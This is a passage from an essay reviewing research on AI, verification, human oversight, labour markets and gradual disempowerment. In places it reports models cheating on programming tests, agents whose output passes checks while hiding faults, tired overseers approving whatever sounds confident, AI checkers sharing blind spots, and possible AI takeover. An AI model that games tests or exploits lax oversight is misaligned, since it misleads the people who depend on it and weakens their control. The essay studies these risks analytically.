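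Experienced workers face a different problem, the Codifier's Curse. Their recorded corrections train their own replacements, as with the bicycle mechanic who marks diagnoses right or wrong. The mechanic might refuse, but other mechanics who know much the same things could provide the corrections instead. Suppose a company offers two experts €100,000 each to record their judgements, and each set of recordings lowers the future earnings of both by €80,000. Either expert gains €20,000 by accepting, whatever the other does, but if both accept, each ends up €60,000 worse off than if both had refused. A union or professional body could in principle hold out for a better price, but Catalini and colleagues think experts around the world are too numerous and scattered to coordinate.

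These pressures also affect who becomes a supervisor. Narayanan and Kapoor describe control as work for a large part of the population, but Catalini and colleagues expect firms to become a "sandwich", with a few directors who set goals, a thick layer of agents, and a few experts who check the results and accept liability. They predict that the expertise needed will keep rising, until most of the value goes to a small group of exceptional experts worldwide. Supervision could then be the most important human job while employing very few people.

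### The Hollow Economy and how to avoid it

If the amount of unchecked AI work keeps growing, Catalini and colleagues expect a "Hollow Economy", in which measured output soars while people get less and less of what they wanted. For example, software might pass its tests but contain a security hole. A tutoring system might earn high satisfaction scores by giving students the answers. An investment fund might report steady profits by taking a risk that rarely goes wrong but eventually does. All this work counts as output and uses up electricity, equipment and money, but the losses appear later, perhaps many at once.

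Their precedents include the 2010 Flash Crash, when trading algorithms helped drive buyers out of the American stock market within minutes, and Zillow's house-buying business, which collapsed in 2021 after its pricing model led it to overpay systematically. But people found out what had happened in both cases, and Zillow's losses made its error hard to ignore. The Hollow Economy requires mistakes to stay hidden long enough, in enough places, for the whole economy to come to depend on them. The model shows how that could happen but does not show that it is likely.

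Two of the proposed remedies, strict liability and compulsory insurance, raise B. In the certificate example, the company would pay for the mechanic's check once it had to bear more than 60% of the harm. Better tools for seeing what agents did shorten t. An ultrasonic crack detector that brought the cost of a check below €3 would solve the problem with no change in the law. Simulated practice, like a pilot's flight simulator, would replace some of the experience that juniors no longer get at work, and public libraries of past failures would keep each firm from having to rediscover the same faults. Catalini and colleagues also want systems that fall back on cautious behaviour when nobody can check them.

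In February 2026 the voice-AI company ElevenLabs launched an insured agent, after insurers used the results of simulated attacks to estimate its risks. But private insurers may not be able to cover damage that spreads through a whole economy. The paper also concedes that simulation is limited, because engineers who can simulate a task perfectly can probably also train an agent to do it.

### Why watching is harder than doing

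Psychologists studied how supervising automated systems affects people long before language models existed. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes operators of largely automated industrial plants, who watched the controls and took over when something failed. Engineers had automated whatever they could and left the operators an arbitrary collection of remaining tasks.

An experienced operator changes a plant's output smoothly, with few adjustments. After months of only watching the machine run it, she loses her sense of timing, so she overshoots and has to correct. She also cannot tell whether the machine is faulty or her last adjustment was wrong. But she takes over when conditions are unusual and require more skill than normal. She also needs to know what the plant has been doing. Manual operators sometimes came in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel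 for this, but an operator who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time.

People also can't just watch more carefully, because experiments on attention had shown that even highly motivated people cannot watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. Making operators write down the readings did not help, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. This is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, who include monitoring for occasional serious faults in their alternative to approving every action. Bainbridge proposed automatic alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm has stopped working.

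She also foresaw the Missing Junior Loop. The first people to supervise an automated plant had once run it by hand, but later generations would lack those skills. She recommended regular hands-on control and practice on simulators, and noted that operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they so rarely have to act.

Mistakes in much office work are easier to fix than mistakes in a chemical plant, because a supervisor can often pause an agent, rerun the job or restore yesterday's files. Bainbridge thought people were impressive problem solvers when they were not short of time. Her point about emergencies therefore applies less well to office work than her point about forgotten skills or what she called the "impossible task": if a firm uses a computer because its judgement is better than a person's, it is unclear on what basis the person should overrule it.

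Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply these ideas to agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's supervisor has to pursue her own goal, follow a plan with many steps, read dense records and foresee the consequences of each action she permits. After many requests, she stops reading closely. She also gets less practice at the work itself, so she becomes worse at recognising a bad request.

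Mitchell and colleagues add that the damage to supervisors could also affect the agents. Developers often treat users' approval as evidence that an agent did well. If tired supervisors approve whatever sounds confident, training on those approvals would favour agents that write smooth, simplified summaries, which are even easier to approve without thought. They suggest this loop could occur, even if no developer wants inattentive users, but do not demonstrate it.

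Their proposals fall into six groups. Here is how each might apply to the bicycle-shop owner who approves her agent's larger purchases:

| Type of change | What the owner might do |
|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | Write down what she would pay before she sees the agent's price |
| Choosing what needs approval | Review the day's large purchases together instead of one at a time |
| Monitoring the supervisor | Have the system slip in a badly overpriced bicycle now and then, to see whether she rejects it |
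| Training | Value a few bicycles each week without the agent |
| Workload | Take fixed breaks, or share long sessions with somebody else |
| Job design | Hire an approver whose pay does not depend on how many bicycles the shop buys |

Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining several of these. They acknowledge that people may dislike systems that slow them down, and that measuring a supervisor's attention is a form of workplace surveillance. They also address the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that somebody must authorise as they happen.

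Cost may be a bigger obstacle. If the mechanic who checks certificates spends a tenth of her paid hours practising unaided, each check costs €20 instead of €18, and the careful company's €1.50 profit becomes a €0.50 loss. Safeguards that keep supervisors competent can therefore push firms towards having no supervisors at all, unless the law also makes carelessness expensive.

### Whether AI can check AI

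The pessimistic argument depends on people having to do the checking. If AI could check AI cheaply and well, human limits would matter far less. The methods of control that Narayanan and Kapoor list already include language models that judge proposed actions, and simple, reliable systems that oversee more capable ones.

Catalini and colleagues reply that the checker may have the same blind spots as the agent it checks. In the certificate example, 10 in every 1,000 certificates miss a cracked fork. Suppose a second AI system reviews each one for €0.50. If its mistakes are unrelated to the agent's and it catches 90% of the errors, one dangerous certificate remains. The company's profit rises to €18.70, more than with no check, and the harm that riders bear falls from €27 to €2.70. But if the cracks don't show in the photographs, a second system looking at the same photographs will miss most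 of them too. If it catches only two of the ten, the remaining eight are still an improvement, but a company that believes only one remains may issue ten times as many certificates. It would then certify 80 dangerous bicycles instead of the original 10.

Shared blind spots are a real problem, but their severity depends on the checker. Catalini and colleagues model them as a penalty, which they assume to be much larger than one but do not measure. They also recommend using models of different origins as checkers, which would make little sense if all AI systems failed in the same way. Different evidence may help even more than a different model, as the ultrasonic detector would here. One of Catalini and colleagues' own examples favours AI checkers. Models learned to cheat on programming tests instead of fixing the code, and another model exposed the cheating by reading their written reasoning.

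Some work is also easy to check even when it was hard to do. Catalini and colleagues give mathematical proofs and protein structures as examples, since one can confirm the answer without understanding how the system found it. Their model also counts any check that becomes a measurable test as ordinary work for machines and uses "verification" only for what is left, so human checking is scarce partly by definition. The amount left matters in practice, and the Codifier's Curse implies that it shrinks, because experts' recorded corrections can train AI checkers as well as agents.

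This criticism weakens the paper's forecast of a human bottleneck more than its policy conclusions. A company that bears little of the harm has too little reason to buy good checks, whether people or machines do the checking. But good AI checkers would also remove many of the supervisory jobs that Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Catalini and colleagues predict that wages will fall to the cost of computing for workers whose tasks AI can both do and check, and they advise those workers to "exit".

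## The view that human work for AI is a passing stage

An office worker who takes that advice could move into manual work that still needs people, such as laying pipes or mending bicycles. Two works from 2025 suggest that she could find such a job, but that the economy would not need her in it for long. In *The Industrial Explosion*, a rough note from the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect robots to take over physical work some years after AI takes over thinking work. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) describes an economy in which people keep working forever, but their wages stop rising while the rest of the economy grows.

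### Why thinking work might go first

Davidson and Hadshar expect machines to master thinking work before physical work, partly because it is easier to learn. An AI system learning bookkeeping can study millions of existing documents, and its mistakes while practising break nothing. Few comparable records exist of people fitting pipes, and collecting them is expensive. Physical tasks also vary more than the tasks in, say, AI research. The technology behind thinking work also improves faster, according to Davidson and Hadshar. The computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years and the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles every year or less, while they guess that robots take one to four years to become twice as efficient. A company can also run millions of copies of a new AI system at once, whereas the inventor of a perfect humanoid robot would need years to build a million.

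In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, expects a smaller gap between AI doing remote work and AI doing physical work. He argues that an AI system able to do every remote job must already be good at spatial reasoning and real-time control, so it could operate a robot too. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the 1940s, which suggests that robots have been limited more by their controllers than by their hardware. If he is right, the delay is mostly the time it takes to build the robots.

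### AI-directed human labour

AI-directed human labour is the first of three stages in Davidson and Hadshar's scenario. In this stage, AI systems could plan physical work that, for a time, only people can carry out. In the second stage, robot factories build more robot factories. The third stage is nanotechnology, where atomic-scale machines might double in number within days or weeks. Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill described the same sequence in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a Forethought podcast from January 2026.

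Suppose a company owns 300 bicycle shops, and each mechanic wears a phone with a camera and a microphone. When a mechanic is about to fit a brake cable the wrong way round, an AI system tells her before she tightens the bolt. It finds that mechanics who take off the rear wheel first finish eight minutes sooner, and by the next morning it has changed everyone's instructions. When a lorry full of wheels breaks down, it reorders the day's repairs in the eleven shops that were waiting for them. Davidson and Hadshar expect AI direction to bring gains through live advice, better processes and coordination across sites.

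Firms could introduce this quickly because none of it needs better robots, although regulation or the workers themselves might slow them down. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that the extra output might come with some loss of freedom for people. They are also unsure about pay, because physical work would be in demand but many more people would be looking for it, and live instruction would make workers easier to replace. For example, a mechanic who earned more because she could diagnose a bearing by ear would lose that advantage if live instruction let a former bookkeeper do the same job in his first week.

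### Where the tenfold gain comes from

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this stage could raise physical output about tenfold:

| Source of the gain | Multiplier | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary workers perform like the best | 2 | The best produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Ordinary firms perform like the best | 3 | Top firms are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average |
| Office workers move into physical jobs | 2 | The pair's own judgement |
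| **Combined** | **12, rounded to 10** | |

The figure for workers comes from two studies of how much performance varies within a job. In one, which covered mostly manual jobs, a worker one standard deviation above the average produced 1.2 times as much as the average, so a worker three standard deviations above it would produce 1.6 times as much. The other study implies 1.9 times. If performance follows a bell curve, only about one worker in 740 is that good. Some of that worker's advantage comes from strength, stamina and years of practice, which an earpiece can't supply. If live instruction closed half the gap between average output and 1.6 times that output, the multiplier would be 1.3.

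A critic in the forum discussion of *The Industrial Explosion* thinks the estimate is too low, because in real data the best workers are often many times better than the average, which a bell curve doesn't capture. Such large gaps seem more likely among programmers than among people who carry bricks.

The multiplier for firms partly double-counts the gain from better workers, since firms are productive partly because they employ good workers. Some top firms also have better machines or can charge higher prices, and better planning won't give every firm those advantages. Davidson and Hadshar allow for the machines by assuming a smaller improvement for firms than for workers, two standard deviations instead of three. But because of the double-counting, the bottom of their range, 1.7, looks safer than 3.

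No study supports the last multiplier. Doubling the number of people without adding workshops, cranes and vans will less than double output. If labour accounts for two-thirds of output, doubling labour alone multiplies output by 2^(2/3), or about 1.6.

With these lower figures, the total gain is 1.3 × 1.7 × 1.6, or about 3.5. Using the top of each range gives 14. Even the low estimate is large. American output per hour of work has grown by about 2% a year since 1950, and at that rate it would take about 40 years to match the gains from better workers and better firms alone. Both totals assume that the supply of materials keeps up. Another critic in the forum discussion notes that a new mine typically takes over a decade of exploration and study, then more than four years of planning and construction. Davidson and Hadshar reply that shortages of raw materials have never stopped economic growth,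 because people found substitutes or new deposits. Their reply is fair about the long run, but less reassuring for a stage that might last only a few years.

### From directed workers to robots

People can only work so fast, however good their instructions. Once AI direction has achieved the easy gains, demand for more physical work makes robots worth building. The cameras that let the system instruct the mechanic would also record how she works, and a lack of this kind of data is what held robots back.

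To estimate how quickly robots could multiply, Davidson and Hadshar imagine that humanoid robots as capable as people suddenly exist at today's robot prices. An American labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot can work day and night, three times as long as a labourer, and under good AI direction it might produce twice as much per hour, which would make its work worth $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. If all the robots' earnings were spent on more robots, their number would double in about that time.

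They consider five months too short, mainly because of the factories. The $100,000 covers the use of an existing factory, whose owner typically recovers the building costs over about ten years. If the number of robots doubles every year, the number of factories must too, and the robots' earnings have to cover the building costs within that year. This makes the factory part of the cost ten times as high. With two years to double, it is five times as high. Even if the entire $100,000 were factory costs, a robot would then need to earn $500,000 in two years, close to the $480,000 it would earn. A new factory also normally takes a year or two to build, and a five-month doubling would require builders to finish one in weeks.

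These problems become less serious at a doubling time of around two years, so Davidson and Hadshar raise their estimate to between one and two years. They then lower it to about a year or less, because they assume that half of a robot's cost today pays for human thinking that AI would do almost for free.

They give more weight to a different calculation. In 2022, American manufacturers produced about half the value of their buildings and machines. At that rate, factories that only built more factories would double in about two years, and better management by AI might shorten that to one year.

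Both calculations assume that firms reinvest everything they produce. In the forum discussion of *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson conceded that today's economy reinvests only about a fifth of its output, and that robots would double five times more slowly at that rate. The five-month calculation also values a robot's work at a human wage. That is reasonable for the first robot but not for the hundred-millionth, which competes mainly with other robots. In Binder's version, a $30,000 robot replaces round-the-clock labour at $30 an hour and pays for itself in six weeks. The difference between six weeks and five months comes mostly from guesses about the price of a robot that is not yet on sale.

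Binder's main estimate has a firmer basis in official tables of what 402 American industries bought from one another in 2017. He replaces workers with robots and chips, then calculates how fast such an economy could grow if it reinvested everything. It doubles about once a year, or in well under two years once he allows for construction time. If it reinvests only half, it doubles every 20 months. But today's economy has few robots or machine tools to make them, so total output would take several years to double for the first time. In the meantime, investors would compete for builders and machinists, and Binder thinks more people might work in factories during the boom than before it.

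These doubling times give a rough idea of how long people would go on doing most physical work. Fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots existed when Davidson and Hadshar wrote. Suppose there are a billion manual workers, and each robot replaces three of them because it never sleeps. Robots must then double almost twelve times to match the human workforce. Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to get cheaper with experience, so that their growth rate doubles after every one to five doublings. Taking three gives these times:

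| First doubling takes | Robots never get cheaper | Growth rate doubles after every three doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year (everything reinvested) | 12 years | 5.6 years |
| 5 years (a fifth reinvested) | 59 years | 28 years |

Carmakers could shorten all of these by converting existing plants to robot production at the start. Even so, the stage could last from a few years to a whole working life, depending mostly on how much of their output people choose to reinvest.

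### Restrepo's model

Restrepo, an economist at Yale, asks what happens to wages in the long run, however fast the change happens. He defines AGI as machines that can do every economically useful task with a finite amount of computing, even if using them isn't always worth the cost. These tasks include physical ones, for which his term "compute" covers energy as well as calculation.

He divides work into two types, bottleneck and supplementary. Output cannot keep growing without bottleneck work, so either the amount of this work grows too or its price rises without limit. His examples include producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science. Supplementary work can stay fixed while the economy grows around it, and its price stays within bounds. He suggests that hospitality, crafts, customer support and perhaps academic economics are of this type.

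If compute keeps growing without limit, machines eventually do every type of bottleneck work. If one type were left entirely to people, its supply would stay fixed while everything else expanded, and its price would rise until doing that work became the most profitable use of compute. Comparative advantage doesn't keep any type exclusively human, because there is eventually enough compute to do some of every type.

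Output then takes a simple form. Let α be the compute a machine needs to replace one hour of human work at some task. A person who works an hour at that task frees α units of compute for other uses, exactly as if the data centres had grown by α. People are most valuable where α is highest. Call that highest value C, the hours they work H, and the total compute Q. With constant returns to scale, which means that doubling all inputs doubles output, output is

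Y = A × (Q + C × H)

where A is the output from one unit of compute. If people have different skills, each skill has its own C, and the human terms add up. Before AGI, people and computers make each other more productive. Once machines can do all the bottleneck work, human work is simply added to what the machines produce.

An invented economy with two tasks, designing and repairing bicycles, shows how this affects pay. Output is the square root of the product of designs and repairs. A machine needs 10 units of compute to replace an hour of design work and 40 to replace an hour of repair work. People work 100 hours in total.

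| Compute | Output | Pay per hour | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 4,000 | 200 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 36,000 | 1,000 | 1.00 | 10% |
| 396,000 | 10,000 | 1.00 | 1% |

Until compute reaches 4,000 units, people do all the repairs and their pay rises as machines produce more designs. Beyond that point, machines start to do repairs too, and pay stays at 1.00. It can't rise further because an employer could buy 40 units of compute instead, and it doesn't fall to zero because those units are useful elsewhere. People are twice as well off as they were without computers, but their share of total income shrinks as the total grows. If everybody stopped working, output would fall by half at 4,000 units of compute and by 1% at 396,000 units, which is what Restrepo's title refers to.

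People who do supplementary work earn less than this ceiling. Their labour is cheap and the compute has better uses, so nobody automates their jobs. *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, a Fortune report (Lichtenberg, 2026), presents this as the paper's main finding, but Restrepo only raises it as a possibility. Nobody knows what share of today's work is supplementary, and if all work turned out to be a bottleneck, machines would do some of the work in every job.

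### When the labour share would have to fall

The formula limits labour's share of income to C × H / (Q + C × H). Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that all the world's computers together perform 10^21. He also cites an estimate, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's work on future computing, that computers might reach 10^54 in the long run. At 10^54, eight billion people could earn at most about one part in 10^26 of all income.

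Today the limit means nothing. All the computers in the world add up to between 1,000 and 100,000 brains, so the formula allows people more than 99.99% of income. (Lichtenberg gives 10^18 as the figure for all human brains combined. It is the upper estimate for one brain, and the slip makes machines look a thousand times ahead of humanity when they are far behind.) Compute would have to grow enormously before the limit had any force:

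| Operations per second in one brain | Growth in compute before the limit is 50% | Growth before it is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 80,000-fold | 8 million-fold |
| 10^18 | 8 million-fold | 800 million-fold |

If compute doubled every year, the limit would reach 50% in 16 to 23 years and 1% in 23 to 30 years.

The labour share could fall sooner than that. The formula uses the compute needed to do a person's job, and keeping accounts may take less compute than matching a whole brain. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara 2025) cites estimates of 10^11 to 10^13 operations for reasoning by language models, against 10^15 to 10^18 a second for skilled movement by robots. At 10^13 per person, an 80-fold increase in compute would lower the limit to 50%. But people in the model move to whatever work saves the most compute, which by these figures is physical work. Restrepo's model thus gives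 much the same result as Davidson and Hadshar's first stage, with people moving from desk jobs to physical work.

Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given, while Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to speed it up by building data centres and power stations. In Restrepo's model, AI can do scientific research, which makes output grow faster than compute, but growth still doesn't explode unless compute does.

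### Whether workers gain along the way

Restrepo proves that workers as a group earn at least as much with AGI as they did before any automation. If they earned less, some could set up a zone without AI and produce what people produced before. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object in *Discussion*, a published response to his chapter, that this is the wrong comparison because today's workers already live in a partly automated economy.

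The bicycle economy shows how much this matters. Suppose compute has reached 36,000 units but no machine can repair a bicycle, however much compute it uses. Machines do all the designing, repairs are scarce, output is 600 and workers earn 3.00 an hour. Then a robot is invented that can do repairs for 40 units of compute an hour. Output rises by two-thirds to 1,000, but pay falls by two-thirds to 1.00. Workers still earn twice what they did before computers, as Restrepo's proof requires.

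Restrepo's own account of the transition includes sudden drops in pay. If compute is scarce, machines take over each task gradually and pay changes smoothly. If better algorithms are scarce, machines take over a task as soon as a method works, and workers who lose their last remaining task this way always take a pay cut, though they may earn very well until then. Lichtenberg reports that some American electricians earn $260,000 a year, and that construction workers on data-centre projects earn about 32% more than those on other sites. These may be the premiums Restrepo describes, although any building boom would raise builders' pay.

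Restrepo's proof also assumes that labour and compute are the only scarce inputs. A zone without AI would need land and energy too, and would have to outbid data centres for them. Restrepo concedes that his argument about wages fails in that case. He replies that the combined total of wages and income from land and other scarce resources would still rise. That would help only the workers who own some of those resources.

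Thompson and colleagues raise a different problem with the definition of AGI. People watch athletics to see how fast humans can run, so more compute may never replace an athlete. Restrepo thinks enough compute can make up for most human qualities, and asks who would insist on a human therapist if a tireless AI team matched the best in the world. Some people surely would, but Thompson and colleagues point out that the disagreement hardly affects growth. Machines need to do only enough tasks for output to keep rising, so athletes could stay in work without the economy depending on them.

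Thompson and colleagues' most serious doubt is about Restrepo's assumption that compute grows without limit. The performance a dollar buys in ordinary processors improved by 48% a year in 1994–2004 but only 8% a year in 2008–2013. The chips used for AI have kept improving for longer, but their components are also approaching the size of atoms. People can also keep jobs that machines can already do if automation costs more. They cite a 2024 study of visual tasks, such as inspecting goods, which estimated that people would remain cheaper for some of them for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. If compute stopped growing, people might never become as marginal as Restrepo expects.

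### One physical task that machines cannot do

Bara, who teaches at the Esade business school in Barcelona, bases his reply on Moravec's paradox, the observation that walking or picking up a cup is harder for machines than mathematics. He supposes that at least one essential physical task is impossible for machines, however much compute they have. If output is the square root of the product of thinking work and physical work, and people do all the physical work, they keep half of all income however large the data centres grow.

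People's half share depends on the formula's elasticity of substitution being exactly one. With a lower elasticity, people would end up with nearly everything, as in the weak-links model, and with a higher one they would end up with nearly nothing. Bara also misreads Restrepo as assuming that all tasks cost the same to automate. Restrepo lets the costs differ and requires only that they be finite.

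The question is whether any human work would really take infinite compute to replace. A human body does skilled physical work on about 100 watts, so it is hard to believe that a machine physically couldn't. In Bara's own example, where the compute needed is very large but finite, machines end up doing everything. Replacing an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much compute as replacing an hour of thinking work, and total compute grows by 22% a year. Machines can take over thinking work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92. During the 81 years in between, people earn half of all income, all of it from physical work.

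The length of that period depends only on the cost gap and on how fast compute grows. Ten million is the widest gap that Bara's cited estimates allow, and the narrowest is 100:

| Physical work costs this much more to automate | Compute grows 22% a year | Compute doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 23 years | 7 years |
| 10 million times | 81 years | 23 years |

Binder argues that a task machines cannot do would hold back growth for only a few years. If people must still do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 can move to it, and production can grow 20-fold before it runs short of workers. At one doubling a year, that takes a little over four years, and by then he expects engineers to have automated the last task too. His calculation assumes that displaced workers, such as accountants and surgeons, can all learn the remaining task. Live AI instruction would help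 them learn it, and nearly everyone with a job might be in the body role during those four years.

### How long the stage might last

Neither account gives a date for the start. In August 2026 Binder wrote that current systems were not close to AGI and that nobody knew whether it would come in 2030 or 2050. Three months later, in the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that they expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They use the term to mean that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. In August the most bullish of them had given only even odds of this happening before 2029. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

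They changed their minds mainly because METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused some 80% of the acceleration. METR's range is wide, from 1.3 to 3 times. The forecasters' own model had given less than a 4% chance of AI speeding up progress this much by November. The speedup is evidence of fast progress but also a reason to distrust the model, and the forecasters say they don't yet know why it was wrong. The simple extrapolations they use alongside it give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

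If they are right about white-collar work, AI-directed human labour could start in earnest around 2028. Robots would then match the human manual workforce in about 2034 if firms reinvested everything, or in the 2050s if they reinvested a fifth, by the robot arithmetic above. Restrepo's limit on the labour share would fall more slowly, not reaching 50% until the 2040s even if compute doubled every year from now.

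The two accounts also disagree about what ends. In Davidson and Hadshar's account, the need for human physical labor ends, and a mechanic who wanted to keep her job would eventually have to work for less than a robot costs to run. In Restrepo's model, she might spend her whole career repairing bicycles on an AI system's instructions, at better pay than she gets now, but she would lose her importance to everyone else.

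Very capable AI could also shorten this stage. Davidson and Hadshar assume that AI thinks only as well as the best people and works with today's robots and factories. One participant in the forum discussion expects much stronger systems to appear on existing computers and to have little use for human labour or ordinary robots. Davidson replied that he saw some chance of skipping the robot stage and going straight to nanotechnology or small-scale biotechnology.

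## The view that losing economic importance means losing control of society

A mechanic whose work no longer matters to the economy might still live well. In Restrepo's model, she earns more than she did before computers. But *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that, by default, people like her would lose their say over how society runs. It describes a slow process in which people hand one task after another to AI, usually for a good reason, until companies, governments and culture no longer respond much to what people want. David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, defended the argument in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and runs a podcast.

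### The argument step by step

Large institutions mostly give people things they want. Shops stock food that people like, and many governments build schools and hospitals. People bring this about partly on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because institutions depend on their work. Even a dictator has to feed the farmers and soldiers, and a clerk who thinks an order is monstrous can stall it by losing the file. Kulveit and colleagues think the influence people have through their work is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

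AI could weaken both kinds. A government with automated offices and an automated army does not depend on clerks and soldiers, and a person without wages has less to spend, so companies have less reason to make what she wants. The argument has several steps, and they are not equally well supported:

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Economies, governments and cultures now broadly serve people | Assumed, as a rough description |
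| They do so partly because they depend on human work and thought | Argued from history, though the evidence is disputed |
| AI will take over most of that work and thought | Assumed |
| People will then lose much of their influence | Argued; this is the central inference |
| Where institutions already reward harmful results, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively | Argued from present cases |
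| Losses in the economy, the state and culture make each other worse | Argued by example; nobody has measured how strongly |
| The loss is permanent and could threaten human survival | Mostly assumed |

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, objects to the third step because these scenarios take uninterrupted progress in AI for granted. If progress stalled after agents had learned desk work but before robots could fit a brake cable, the economy would still depend on millions of mechanics and other people in the body role, and most of the later steps would not follow.

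### How the losses feed each other

Duvenaud accepts that comparative advantage could leave people with some work they can profitably do, but he doubts that employers would hire them to do it. He points out that firms don't hire twelve-year-olds, even though one might work for a dollar an hour. He expects companies to see adults similarly, as unreliable and risky to involve in anything important.

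For a while this might feel like prosperity, because nearly everything would get cheaper. Duvenaud expects the danger to come later, when people and machines compete for things in fixed supply, such as land. Suppose a household earns €50,000 a year and pays €10,000 of it for the land under its home. The economy then grows fiftyfold while the household's income grows fourfold. If land keeps the same share of total income, the household now earns €200,000, but its plot costs €500,000 a year. It has to move, even though it can buy four times as much of anything whose price hasn't changed.

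Duvenaud expects governments funded by machines to see citizens mainly as a source of demands. People with no wages would depend on state payments, so campaigning for a larger payment would become the only way to get ahead, and governments would be tempted to restrict protest. His interviewer pointed out that citizens with more free time than ever and AI systems to help them organise might be harder to ignore. Duvenaud replied that this is exactly why governments would crack down. That is possible, but only if the crackdown comes before the citizens win, and he gives no strong reason to expect that it would.

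Culture is the least developed part of the argument. AI systems already write much of what people read, and they may increasingly write for each other. Duvenaud's example is GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI tried to retire in August 2025 but restored after an outcry from users who had grown attached to it. He concedes that nobody lost power, since the users got what they wanted. But the case shows that people will press for resources to go to an AI system, even one its developer meant to switch off.

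To see how the three could interact, suppose the law requires a human inspector to sign every bicycle safety certificate. A company that uses AI for everything else grows rich and spends some of its profit lobbying against the rule. Most people get their news from AI systems and think of human inspectors as slow and careless, so few object. Parliament repeals the rule, the inspectors lose their jobs, and the company has more money for its next campaign. Feedback can also run the other way. If inspectors publicized enough mistakes, voters might demand stricter rules and weaken the company. Kulveit and colleagues show how a downward spiral could work, but the examples don't establish which kind of feedback would be stronger.

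### Why no AI has to seek power

On this view, people could lose control of society even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. It doesn't require a system with its own goals to deceive people and seize control, which is what happens in the more familiar stories of AI catastrophe.

If fewer patients died under AI surgeons than under human ones, a hospital that insisted on human surgeons would look reckless. Duvenaud compares it to letting a child operate on "Take Your Kid to Work Day". Banks, ministries and armies would face the same choice, and their individually sensible decisions would together produce a society in which people make no important decisions, even though nobody chose that outcome. Online video already works a little like this. Many producers of clickbait would prefer to make something better, and many viewers regret watching it, but producers who stop making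 it lose their audience. Giving every producer a perfectly loyal AI would not change this, because the audience would still reward clickbait.

Duvenaud calls it the biggest reason for hope that loyal AI systems could at least warn people where things were heading. But he worries that people can see a disaster coming and still fail to coordinate, as they did before the First World War, and that a government that lets AI help with tax returns may not let it help organise an effective protest against that government. Tom Davidson, a co-author of *The Industrial Explosion*, has objected that people who keep their wealth would still use their spending to direct much of what AI produces.

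Duvenaud doubts that the process would stay gradual to the end. He thinks people's connection to the state would most likely weaken for some time before a coup or a conventional AI takeover ended their remaining control. He puts the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70% to 80%, but doesn't divide it between slow and fast routes. He counts futures full of thriving beings that have replaced humanity as doom, and says his estimate would be only 5% to 10% if he considered those futures good.

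### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) makes a similar argument, focused on money. It claims that states and companies look after ordinary people partly because people bring in taxes and profits, and partly because people can threaten their hold on power by voting or revolting. AI that replaces labour removes the first reason and may weaken the second.

Schooling illustrates how a government's incentives could change. Suppose a government spends €10,000 training a pupil, who then pays €15,000 more in tax over her working life. The government gains €5,000, so it has a financial reason to fund the training even if it doesn't care about children. If AI does most work and the training adds only €1,000 to her taxes, the government loses €9,000 per pupil. It might still run good schools because voters insist on it or because it cares about children, but it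 would no longer have a financial reason to. Drago and Laine use this argument to answer people who say that parents will always want human teachers. They agree that parents will, but ask who would have a reason to fund the schools.

The term "intelligence curse" comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries that depend on oil or minerals to neglect their citizens. Drago and Laine expect the AI version to be worse. Oil runs out, which gives its owners some reason to develop other industries, whereas AI keeps improving. An oil state also needs people to run its offices and its army, and AI could replace them. One sign of the curse would be governments getting a larger share of their revenue from company taxes. These taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

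Norway is also the obvious problem for the argument, since it is rich in oil, democratic and generous to its citizens. Drago and Laine reply that it had strong institutions before it found oil and that few countries could copy it. They think culture and institutions can resist the resource curse, but they expect incentives to prevail in the long run. The argument from incentives therefore shows that established democracies would lose the financial reward they now get for treating people well, but not that they would fail.

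Drago and Laine do consider people who still have jobs. They think agents might pay people for manual work until robots improve, much as oil states need workers to extract the oil. But oil workers are a discouraging precedent, because a state can depend completely on a few thousand of them and still neglect everyone else. If AI needed only a small number of people for physical work, those people might do well without protecting anyone else.

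### The route through lost skill

In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025), a researcher at the University of Antwerp, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Krook imagines AI that is much wiser than people and acts in their interests. People would ask it what to eat, whom to marry and how to vote, because deciding for themselves would lead to worse results. They would gradually lose the ability to decide, so they could not easily take back control.

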